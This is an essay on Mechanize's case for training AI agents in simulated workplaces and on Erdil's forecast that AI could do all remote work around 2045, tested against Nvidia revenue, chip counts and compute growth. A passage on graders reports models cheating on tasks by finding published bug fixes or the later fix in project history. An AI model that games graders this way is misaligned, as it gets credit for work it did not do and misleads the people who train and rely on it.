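The founders of Mechanize think a lack of training data holds AI agents back more than a lack of algorithms does. In their essay on automating software engineering, Erdil and colleagues concede that AI models learn much less efficiently than people, from which some skeptics conclude that the whole approach is doomed. Erdil and colleagues respond with the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods using huge amounts of computing power tend to beat algorithms designed by hand. They think these methods lack material to learn from. All the text available in 1980 would have been far too little to train GPT-4, even with enough chips, and they think companies in 2025 were just as short of material for training agents.

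Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) compare two older systems in *Sweatshop data is over*. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training than OpenAI's GPT-3 but could only play Go, because it had learned only from games of Go. GPT-3 had learned from ordinary language and could write essays, translate and program.

This is consistent with Erdil's view that the brain has better algorithms than AI, because AI with worse algorithms needs more practice. Companies know how to buy that practice, but nobody knows how to order a better learning algorithm. The bet could fail if someone found an algorithm that learned a job from a few examples, since much of the demand for training data would then disappear.

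In Mechanize's approach to building a capable agent, a model first learns to imitate professionals from data on them doing the job, so that it succeeds at least occasionally. It then practices in simulated workplaces, where training rewards success. Erdil and colleagues expect that, after enough varied practice, the model will be able to learn at work from its real successes and failures, as a new employee does.

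Mechanize sells its simulated workplaces to the leading AI laboratories, so it gains if they believe this account. According to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), the company raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million. Under the deal with Google reported that August, Mechanize would remain a separate company and keep its technology, while Google would get a non-exclusive license and hire some of the staff. The reported price, more than three times the April valuation, shows how badly Google wanted better programming agents, but not whether practice in simulated workplaces produces general ability.

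### Inside a training environment

A reinforcement learning environment consists of the actions a model can take and everything that determines what those actions do. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter issue, give the example of a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings, prices and filters. The task is a written request, such as to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on certain dates. The model receives a structured description of each page and can click on things or type into fields. When it answers, a program called a grader checks whether it chose the right listing.

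The grader's score is the reward. In a common method, the model attempts the same task many times, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing because no attempt is better than another. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. At 2 percent, there is about a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Mechanize's route begins with imitation because a model that has never seen a job done might fail every time.

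Even then, the model learns little from each attempt. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out that a model trained to predict text can learn from every token, while a model trained by reward may produce thousands or millions of tokens before it gets a result. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and averages about 0.2 bits when 3 percent of attempts succeed.

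Mechanize's environments imitate an office, with email, Slack, code editors and browsers. Besiroglu told the *New York Times* that building one was like "creating a very boring video game", according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. In May 2026, the company published one of its harder tasks as a benchmark, described in Mechanize's *Introducing GBA Eval*. An agent has 24 hours to write an emulator that lets a computer run games made for the Game Boy Advance console. Epoch AI explains that the graders feed the same button presses to the new emulator and an established one, Mesen2, and compare the resulting video frames. Other tests check the sound and individual functions.

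### Work that is hard to grade

An emulator is relatively easy to grade because a good one already exists to compare it with. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that much of an engineer's work has no such reference. Clients often don't know exactly what they want. Code can pass every test and still be hard for the next engineer to change. Some early choices are almost impossible to reverse, and the damage may appear only months later, long after a simulated project has ended. Nobody can tell whether an agent could do the job without an engineer unless these parts of it can be graded.

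Mechanize described its partial solution in a guide for job applicants. Its engineers combine ordinary software tests with a second AI model that scores the work against written criteria. The tests are reliable, but they require instructions that spell out details a real client would leave open. An AI grader can accept many different solutions, but it may give the same work different scores. One engineer usually spends about a week on a task, mostly on making the grader fair.

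In one useful failure the guide describes, the model settles an unclear point by itself when it should have asked the people affected. In a useless one, the model is told to push its work to the main branch, the main version of the code, and pushes it to the main branch of its own copy of the project. The grader checks only the original and gives the model a zero. Training on that score would teach the model about the grader but not about engineering.

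Models also exploit graders. The people Barber and Denain interviewed called this their biggest concern about quality, although models had become better behaved over the previous year. A model asked to fix an old bug might search for the published solution, or look in the project's history for the later change that fixed it. Besides creating a safety problem, each successful cheat trains the model to cheat instead of doing the work.

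Simulations can also leave out what makes a job difficult. In 2025, Erdil and colleagues complained that most environments did not let a model work with more than two people at once, and that a standard connection to Slack had no search or notifications. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful. Better engineering can fix these faults, but it is harder to simulate a client who changes her mind for reasons the task's designer didn't anticipate.

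### How much practice agents might need

Before GPT-3, developers had to adapt a language model to each task separately. GPT-3 had trained on such varied text that it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, June 2025) predicted that reinforcement learning would soon give models the same ability, once they trained in thousands of different environments. It also estimated how much simulated work a much larger training run would use.

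Barnett and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that learned from about 600,000 mathematics problems. If each problem takes a person five minutes, the full set takes 3 million minutes, or 5.7 years of nonstop work. The model's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Barnett and colleagues then considered a company that used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for the first stage of training a leading model, which they put at roughly 6 × 10^26 operations. That is 1,000 times as much, so at the same ratio of tasks to computing power, the run would need about 6,000 years of tasks. Given the uncertainty, their final estimate was on the order of 10,000 years.

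The main assumption is that the amount of computing per hour of human work stays the same. This depends on how long the tasks take people, how many attempts the model makes at each one, how often it returns to the same tasks, and how large the model is. Barnett and colleagues say they have little data on how the number of attempts and repetitions will change. The effect of changing one assumption at a time is easy to calculate:

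| Assumption | Task time needed for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|
| Same as DeepSeek-R1, at five minutes per problem | 5,700 years |
| Each problem takes a person ten minutes | 11,400 years |
| The model makes twice as many attempts per task | 2,900 years |
| Each attempt uses ten times as much compute for the same work | 570 years |

The last case is quite possible, since newer models may be larger and reason for longer, so the estimate could be too high by a factor of ten. More importantly, the estimate shows how much practice a large computing budget could support, not how much an agent needs to become good at unfamiliar work. The only support for a link between the two is the comparison with GPT-3, whose training text would have taken people tens of thousands of years to write.

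These are also continuous years of 8,760 hours. Barnett and colleagues compare their total with the effort behind products such as Windows Server 2008 and the video game GTA V, which they estimate took around 10,000 years each. If those are working years of about 2,000 hours, the training run would need over four times as much work as one of these products.

A company like Mechanize could not make this many tasks by hand. If each task took a person eight hours to complete, 10,000 years would be about 11 million tasks. Mechanize had around 35 staff, so if each person made one task a week, it could make fewer than 2,000 a year.

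### Rebuilding existing software

Barnett and colleagues proposed replication training as a way around this. A model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. Grading mostly means giving both programs the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The internet has plenty of software to draw on, just as it had plenty of text for training language models, and tasks could range from small encryption tools to websites and games.

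The work should teach a model to follow long instructions precisely and to notice and fix its own mistakes. It should also teach persistence, because a program that is nearly right still fails. These are among the abilities agents lacked on OSWorld 2.0. But engineers rarely have to copy a program exactly, and someone still has to write tests that cover everything it does. Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication training will be the last step before work is fully automated. They think it could produce agents that complete very complex projects from an exact specification but are poor at management and at planning outside software.

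Agents have since become much better at this kind of task. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, agents must rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code and match their output exactly, including on hidden tests. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent, but every model failed the most complex tasks, and a single attempt at one of them cost $2,600. Clark (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, a job that Epoch AI and METR think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent on MirrorCode.

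The largest example comes from Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that kept crashing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he converted its 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026 with an early version of Claude Fable 5. He estimates that a small team would have needed a full year.

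Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new language, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. Dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel, and each copy that wrote code had at least two others checking its work for mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that Claude then spent around 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that kept the program from compiling. Claude next worked on making the program pass Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Willison (2026) found that by July the new version was already running inside Claude Code, apparently on millions of devices.

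The port is good evidence that agents can replicate a large program when they have the original and thorough tests. It was easier than a MirrorCode task in one way, because Claude could read the source code. It also needed an expert, Sumner, who chose the approach, watched the work for most of the 11 days and changed the process when it went wrong. This is close to the management that Barnett and colleagues expected replication training not to teach. Anthropic owns Bun, so this account is a company's description of its own product.

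### What laboratories bought and what they got

Laboratories have bought environments on a large scale, as Mechanize predicted. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies selling them. A copy of a website often cost about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Anthropic was working with more than a dozen suppliers and had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a September 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite. Sellers have also moved beyond programming. Fortune (2026) reports that Deeptune, a rival of Mechanize, raised $43 million to simulate the work of accountants and customer support staff, among others.

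Prices have been lower than Mechanize expected. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (August 2025) predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They expected a model to produce 500,000 tokens in each of 64 attempts, which would cost $480 at $15 per million tokens, or $2,400 if the task were used in five training runs. They argued that it would be foolish to waste so much computing power on a $100 task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed early in 2026 mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000. The prediction was right about the direction of prices, but the calculation overstates the laboratory's computing costs because it uses the price customers pay for tokens, which includes a markup.

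A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Each task would have to take a person about 175 hours, more than a month of full-time work, for the total to reach 10,000 years. At $200 each, about two working days per task would be enough, but cheap tasks are the kind Erdil and colleagues warn against. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, a code-sharing site, to train its V3.2 model. Even at a full working day each, these would come to only about 23 years.

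The most important prediction is that practice in many environments would help models do work they had never practiced. Kourabi and Patel show that reinforcement learning and related training can improve models a lot. They write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, so for 18 months nearly all of the improvement came from this kind of training. But the overall improvement is not enough to tell how much of it was on tasks resembling those in training. Laboratories keep most of their environments secret, and even the suppliers often don't know how the laboratories use them.

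Laboratories' purchases suggest that skills transfer only to a limited extent between tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but help less with other abilities. Kourabi and Patel attribute better work in PowerPoint and Excel directly to more training of this kind. If practice in one program carried over easily to others, laboratories would have less reason to buy copies of hundreds of websites. Mechanize could reply that general ability comes only after training on that many. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores fits this reply, because those games were new to the models, although outsiders cannot tell how much the models had practiced on similar ones. The low success rate on OSWorld 2.0 fits it poorly, since laboratories had already spent heavily on computer use.

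The online essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* questions the argument that earlier training disappointed only because the environments were bad, and that good ones would therefore bring a sudden jump. Another reason for doubt is practical. Barber and Denain found that the hardest part of the business is making more tasks without lowering their quality. If good environments arrive gradually, the gains from them probably will too. So far, the evidence better supports Mechanize's claim about the value of realistic practice than its prediction of a GPT-3 moment.

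Some of Mechanize's predictions about the people who make training data were also too sweeping. In July 2025, Besiroglu and colleagues declared that the era of low-paid data labeling was over and that progress would depend on full-time experts. In the *TIME* article *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?*, Perrigo (2025) agreed that the big money had moved to experts. But Milagros Miceli, who studies data workers at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told him that the number of low-paid workers was growing. Many people who once labeled data now check the output of AI models. Experts may now be the scarce input for the best models, but AI companies still rely on low-paid workers.

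### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. He argues that building up context, examining their failures and improving with practice make people useful at work more than raw intelligence does. A language model starts each new assignment with the abilities it had on the first day. Users can write it better instructions, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong.

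He also sees a dilemma in the market for environments. If models will soon learn on the job, laboratories have little reason to teach them spreadsheets and web browsing in advance. If they won't, AI that can do most jobs is not close. Mechanize replies that models would gain this ability to learn through practice. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, yet it learned to pick up tasks from a few examples, and Erdil and colleagues expect rich environments to produce a stronger form of this ability. If they are right, the success of these environments would eventually reduce the need for them and shrink their market.

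For now, AI companies learn from deployment in batches. Kourabi and Patel describe how Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, select data from their users and train their own models on it. The agent therefore learns from its use only when engineers train the next version. According to The Decoder, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and David Silver instead propose an agent that learns continuously from its own experience.

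Within a single project, agents rely on written notes, and these can work better than Patel's comparison suggests. Early in the Bun port, several copies of Claude kept disrupting one another's work with commands that put aside or deleted unfinished changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule against this to the instructions, and the work resumed. Throughout the port, he changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand. But he decided what the lesson was, and the rule helped only agents that received it. Notes are also a poor way to pass on skills that experts cannot put into words, and Besiroglu and colleagues consider those skills the scarce ingredient in training.

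If agents start learning directly from real work, companies with many users will have an advantage that Mechanize cannot sell to their rivals. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail and can see how hundreds of millions of people use them, though Kourabi and Patel thought internal politics was slowing its use of that knowledge. Google has also made Gmail harder for others to copy. Amazon blocks most AI agents from its site and has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping agent. Blocked agents can get some of the practice they miss in a simulated shop, but they cannot learn there what real customers return.

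## The forecast of full remote-work automation around 2045

In April 2025, Erdil gave even odds that AI would be able to do all remote work by around 2045, and about a 30 percent chance that it would within ten years. He reached the date partly by projecting AI revenue forward at its growth trend until it matched the wages of everyone who could work remotely, and partly by comparing the computing power of the world's AI chips with that of human brains. In the interview with Patel that month, he and Besiroglu also reasoned from how much more computing power AI might need to gain the abilities it still lacked.

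### What the forecast covers

The forecast leaves out physical work. By an estimate that Erdil uses, remote jobs account for 46 percent of American wages, so the forecast could come true even if AI automated none of the jobs that pay the other 54 percent. Erdil told Patel that he meant a system able to do "literally everything" that people can do remotely, so AI could do most remote work years before 2045 without contradicting him. Besiroglu's date was about five years, or 20 percent, earlier, which means 2040 or 2041.

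In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord observes that Erdil has moved his forecast earlier since 2023, while Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, has moved his later. In 2026, Ord still cited 2045 as Erdil's date.

Besiroglu said he would revise his views considerably if OpenAI's revenue reached $500 billion a year. Revenue of $100 billion a year would not surprise him much, because he thought OpenAI was fairly likely to reach it.

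### From wages to revenue

No statistic tracks how close AI is to doing all remote work. Erdil notes that extending the trend in labor's share of the American economy would put full automation a century or more away. Trends in how intelligent AI seems have the opposite problem, because nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do a whole job. He prefers to use revenue, particularly Nvidia's, because the company reports it every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI laboratories.

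He then needs to know how much revenue would correspond to full automation, and he uses what people now earn for remote work. Labor receives about 60 percent of American output, which his figures put at roughly $27 trillion a year, and remote jobs receive 46 percent of that:

$27 trillion × 0.6 × 0.46 = about $7.4 trillion a year

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying the US figure by four gives a global estimate of $30 trillion. Erdil lowers this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

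Nvidia's sales were running at about $156 billion a year in early 2025. If they doubled every year, they would reach the $20 trillion threshold in about seven years. Erdil considers such steady growth unrealistic. By his figures, internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, and then grew about a tenth as fast after the dot-com crash.

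He therefore assumes that the growth rate falls by around 30 percent each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 years, and so on:

1 + 1.43 + 2.04 + 2.92 + 4.16 + 5.95 + 8.50 = 26 years

The last two doublings take more than half of that time. Erdil writes that the exact figure of 30 percent affects the date but not the conclusion, because any slowdown would put full automation multiple decades away. The same calculation with other rates doesn't support this:

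| Fall in growth at each doubling | Years to $20 trillion from early 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 15 |
| 30% | 26 |
| 40% | 52 |
| 50% | 127 |

If growth slows mildly, the forecast date falls in the mid-2030s. A forecast of 20 years or more requires growth to fall by at least about 25 percent at each doubling. The revenue argument therefore depends on how sharply growth slows, and Erdil's evidence for that is one earlier boom and two years of Nvidia's results.

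### Nvidia's sales since the forecast

In early 2025, Nvidia's results pointed to a slowdown. Its annualized revenue, which is a quarter's revenue times four, had risen by roughly $20 billion every quarter since the start of 2023. With a constant increase, the growth rate halves each time revenue doubles. At that pace, revenue would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, a projection Erdil thought far too pessimistic.

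NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $35.1 billion for the quarter to October 2024 and $57.0 billion for the same quarter of 2025. By the quarter to October 2026, revenue had reached $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The table compares these results with three projections from October 2024, in billions of dollars a year:

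| Quarter to | Actual | $20 billion more each quarter | Yearly doubling, slowing by 30% per doubling | Yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| October 2025 | 228 | 220 | 281 | 281 |
| July 2026 | 385 | 280 | 404 | 472 |
| October 2026 | 463 | 300 | 456 | 561 |

Annualized revenue rose by almost the same amount each quarter during the first year, but growth then accelerated. Between July and October 2026, it rose by $78 billion, about four times the earlier quarterly increase.

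Erdil's path of slowing growth comes within 2 percent of Nvidia's latest revenue result, but the slowdown that his date depends on has not begun. On his path, revenue grows by 100 percent in the first year and 62 percent in the second, whereas Nvidia's revenue grew by 62 percent and then 103 percent.

Nvidia would need 5.4 more doublings from its October 2026 level to reach $20 trillion. If it doubled every year, it would get there in 2032. If its growth instead slowed by 30 percent at each doubling from now on, as Erdil assumes, it would take another 14 years, until around the end of 2040. Two strong years have brought that date forward by about ten years. Nvidia's suppliers are preparing for further growth, since its purchase commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. But those orders cover only the next few years, and most of the wait in Erdil's calculation comes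 after 2030.

### What Nvidia's sales measure

Nvidia's revenue is an uncertain guide to automation even if the projection is right. A commenter on Sharmake's Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay called the revenue a "really bad proxy" because it measures the resources that go into AI, not what AI produces. Companies buy chips to meet the demand they expect, and that demand may not appear.

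Many of the chips also do work that has little to do with replacing employees. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and to systems such as those that choose advertisements and posts for social media. However, Nvidia's sales exclude competing chips. Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

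The threshold could be much too high because it assumes that customers would pay as much for AI's work as they now pay people. If competition drove the price down to a tenth of today's wages, AI could do all of today's remote work for $2 trillion a year, about two doublings above Nvidia's sales in October 2026. Erdil, however, expects AI to have only a small cost advantage at first on the tasks it masters last. Customers might also buy far more of the work if it were cheap. Both would raise the revenue, but neither is a reason to expect it to equal what people earn today.

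Revenue can also lag behind ability, because a company may take years to reorganize around a system that could already do its staff's work. Revenue would then reach the threshold later than the date Erdil is trying to predict. This lag matters less for chip sales than for AI companies' sales, because data centers have to buy chips before customers can use them.

Another reader of the repost expected a slowdown for a reason that doesn't depend on the comparison with the internet. Chip factories have supplied AI companies quickly by giving them capacity that once served other customers. Once that capacity has all been shifted, further growth requires new factories. This reader expected the fast growth in AI computing power to end between 2027 and 2033. Besiroglu and Erdil said in the interview with Patel that AI chips used only a small part of the most advanced manufacturing capacity, which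 means there was still room for this kind of growth in 2025.

### Enough chips to match human brains

In his other calculation, Erdil assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. A natural time for AI's work to overtake human work in economic importance is therefore when the world's AI chips have more total processing power than all human brains combined.

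He estimates that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, so 8 billion brains perform about 8 × 10^24. By 2045, at the current rate of improvement in chips, he expects a dollar to buy 3 × 10^20 operations. At $10 trillion a year, which he calls generous, the world could then afford:

3 × 10^20 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^33 operations a year, or about 10^26 per second

This is roughly 12 times the total for human brains. The extra allows for the possibility that AI needs more computing power than a brain to do the same work, although Erdil says it could need less.

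When he wrote, the world was far below both numbers. Nvidia's data center chips together performed about 4 × 10^21 operations per second in late 2024, equal to 4 million brains. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million were probably running, since data centers take time to install new chips. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision Erdil uses, so the chips sold by then could perform about 2 × 10^22 operations per second. That total covers all the main manufacturers, whereas his figure covers only Nvidia.

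Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100 equivalent by speed at 8-bit arithmetic, while Erdil counts 16-bit operations. The difference hardly affects the comparison, because chips usually run about half as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 8-bit.

Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap between two generations of chips. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year from the roughly 4 million H100 equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025, the total reached almost 40 million by the end of September 2026. That is ten times Erdil's late-2024 figure, but only one H100 equivalent for every 200 people.

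How soon the chips catch up depends on spending. The next table extends that estimate under two assumptions. In the first, total capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. In the second, world spending on chips stays at its late-2026 level, but each dollar buys about 30 percent more computing power every year, the rate Epoch AI gives.

| Computing power reached | Growth of 2.5 times a year | No further growth in spending |
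|---|---|---|
| All human brains, 8 × 10^24 | 2032 | 2043 |
| Erdil's figure for 2045, 10^26 | 2035 | 2052 |

Erdil's date falls between the two results that assume no further growth in spending. Spending could also fall, for example if investors lost confidence. But on this calculation, a median of 2045 no longer looks cautious unless AI needs considerably more computing power than people do.

### Whether brains are a good yardstick

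Erdil's threshold also counts the brains of children, retired people and manual workers, who do no remote work, and counts everyone for 24 hours a day. If, for illustration, a billion people worked remotely for 2,000 hours a year, their brains would perform about 2.3 × 10^23 operations per second during that work, averaged over the year, or 1/35 of Erdil's total. At the recent rate of growth, the world's chips would pass that lower figure in 2028.

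Two corrections raise the number of chips required. Chips rarely run at their advertised speed, and companies don't use all of them to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training. Together, these corrections might raise the required number several times over, but that would offset only part of the thirty-five-fold reduction. Better software and chip designs let the same number of operations do more work. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

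Having as much computing power as all human brains would provide enough AI workers only if a system already existed that could do the work. Erdil estimates that one H100 matches one brain, yet in 2025 no amount of computing power could have made a model into a reliable accountant. The number of chips limits how many jobs AI can do at once, but when AI learns to do them depends on training, which the comparison with brains leaves out.

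### Revenue per chip

Erdil cited low revenue per chip as evidence against some forecasters' expectation that AI's economic value will jump once models become general enough, without a matching increase in hardware. In early 2025, the world had a few million H100 equivalents and the AI industry earned perhaps a few tens of billions of dollars a year, or about $10,000 per H100 equivalent, which was close to the world's output per person. Revenue per chip had stayed about the same since the release of ChatGPT although models had become far more capable, so the growth in revenue had come from additional chips.

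Erdil saw no reason to expect revenue per AI chip to rise dramatically until AI had automated much of the economy, and he would not have been surprised if it fell before 2030. His estimate divides the AI industry's revenue by all the world's AI chips. Many of those chips run other services, so the figures for a single AI company are a better test.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic had annualized revenue of $9 billion and used about 1.19 million H100 equivalents. Its revenue per H100 equivalent was therefore about $7,600 a year, or between $5,200 and $10,700 given Epoch AI's uncertainty about the number of chips, so Erdil's claim still held.

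Anthropic's annualized revenue rose to $30 billion by the end of March 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion in May. To keep annual revenue per H100 equivalent at $10,000, the company would have needed 4.5 million of them by May, nearly four times as many as in December. It probably had far fewer, since Epoch AI expected Anthropic's computing power to grow about fourfold over all of 2026, and reports put its spending on computing at $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. Even if Anthropic had doubled its chips between December and May, each H100 equivalent would have brought in about $19,000 a year.

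The figure could be somewhat lower, because cloud companies such as Amazon also run Anthropic's models on chips that the estimate leaves out. Increasing the chip count by a quarter, as Epoch AI suggests, lowers it to about $15,000. Prices for rented chips rose by around 30 percent in 2026, a sign that demand was outpacing supply.

This is the clearest case in which events have gone against Erdil's reasoning. Revenue per chip seems to have doubled within months at one of the largest AI companies, long before AI had automated most of the economy. One company's rapid growth may not last, and some of the added revenue may have come from competitors, whose chips then earned less. A doubling is also far smaller than the increase of several orders of magnitude that Erdil was mainly arguing against.

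His revenue and computing calculations are not independent evidence for a date around 2045, because revenue equals the number of chips multiplied by what each one earns. If each H100 equivalent earns $10,000 a year, AI needs 2 billion of them to earn $20 trillion a year, about 50 times the estimated total for September 2026. At $19,000 each, it needs about 1 billion. Slower or faster chip production would therefore shift the dates from both calculations in the same direction.

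### How much more computing power AI might need

Some forecasters have long estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system with human-level abilities, and when companies could afford it. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. She used several "biological anchors", amounts of computation in nature that might be similar to what AI training requires.

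Her lowest anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32. At 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, that is 10^24 operations. Her highest assumes that training takes as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first ones appeared, which is about 10^41 operations. The other anchors lie between these two and are based on a model's size, which might be comparable to the brain's, and estimates of how much data it would need.

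Cotra weighted the anchors to get a probability for every amount of computation. She combined this with forecasts of chip prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. Her median date for AI that transforms the world was around 2050, and two years later she moved it to around 2040.

The anchors cover 17 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so the date depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets. Companies have already passed the lowest anchor, the computation in a human upbringing. Barnett and colleagues estimate that the first stage of training a leading model used about 6 × 10^26 operations, 600 times that amount. The training did not produce a system that could do every remote job, and nobody knows how much more computing power that would take.

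In 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed the direct approach, which avoids biological comparisons. It uses a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Part of the loss is unavoidable because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, called the excess loss, measures how far the model's writing differs from a person's.

An ideal judge reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or a model wrote it. If the model's excess loss is e, measured in natural logarithms, each token it writes gives the judge e units of evidence on average, so the judge needs about 2.3 ÷ e tokens to reach odds of ten to one. Halving the excess loss therefore doubles the length of text the model can write before the judge identifies the writer as a model. Scaling laws describe how loss falls as training grows. Under the laws researchers commonly used at the time, halving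 the excess loss takes roughly a hundred times as much computing power.

If a model could write scientific papers that nobody could distinguish from a scientist's, it could presumably do the reasoning in them too. Barnett and Besiroglu treated the computing power needed for such a model as an upper limit, because AI might learn to do a job well without imitating people so closely. The method works best for tasks that produce text. It is harder to tell from a model's loss whether it can notice that a client has changed her mind or keep a project going for months.

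### Counting the missing abilities

In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu made a simpler argument from computing power. The compute used for training had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over about ten years. In that time AI had gained perhaps three major abilities: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning with mathematics and code. That is about one for every three orders of magnitude. AI might still need to stay coherent over long tasks, act independently, and understand images and other media as fully as people do.

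Besiroglu estimated that computing power could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before data centers, power plants and chip factories took up a sizable share of the world's output. After that, its growth could be only about as fast as the economy and chip technology allowed, and each new ability would take longer to arrive.

This strongly affects the date. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) until 2030 and about 60 percent a year (0.2 orders of magnitude) afterwards. Each further order of magnitude that AI needs would take 1.4 years before 2030 and five years after it. These rates are illustrative, but Epoch AI reports that compute for the largest training runs has recently grown four- to fivefold a year.

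| Abilities still missing in early 2025 | Orders of magnitude needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 2029 |
| Two | 6 | 2042 |
| Three | 9 | 2057 |

In this example, a median of 2045 corresponds to needing 6.5 orders of magnitude, or slightly more than two missing abilities. Someone who accepts the rest of the calculation but thinks only one ability is missing would expect full automation before 2030. The growth pattern also helps explain how someone can give AI a good chance of doing all remote work soon and still have a median decades away. If the next few orders of magnitude are not enough, the rest take a long time.

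Patel objected that recent abilities had required little extra computing power. By his account, turning a language model into ChatGPT took about 1 percent more, and training models to reason also took only a small fraction of the total. He suggested that the ability to act independently might require just as little. Besiroglu replied that these steps look easy only in hindsight, because they relied on years of progress in models, data and hardware. In 2015, he said, building a reasoning model would have seemed impossible.

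Patel also argued that computer work consists of many tasks like booking a flight, which Erdil expected AI to manage by the end of 2025. Erdil answered that hardly anyone's job is just booking flights, and that combining the steps of a job is much harder than doing each one separately. A list of three missing abilities could therefore be too short, and a list made after AI succeeds might look quite different.

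Progress since the interview supports Patel's position. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would have grown by a little over one order of magnitude between April 2025 and late 2026. In that time, agents became much better at long tasks and unfamiliar games. They still fail at much ordinary computer work, so AI has not fully acquired any of the three abilities. But if each ability required three orders of magnitude more compute, large gains in several of them at once would have been unlikely so soon.

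The predicted slowdown in computing power has better support. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They can therefore still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If their share started at 20 percent and grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five.

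From then on, they could grow only as fast as total chip production. Spending on AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. Fourfold annual growth in computing power would require that spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would add chips for years and researchers could keep improving their methods.

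There is therefore reason to expect growth in computing power to slow, but it may never fall to the lower rate if AI that can do half of all remote work adds enough to the economy to pay for the next round of chips. Erdil expects such a feedback loop but assumes that it starts only after AI has automated much of the economy. GATE, Epoch AI's economic model linking automation to computing power, allows investment to respond earlier.

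### Other forecasts

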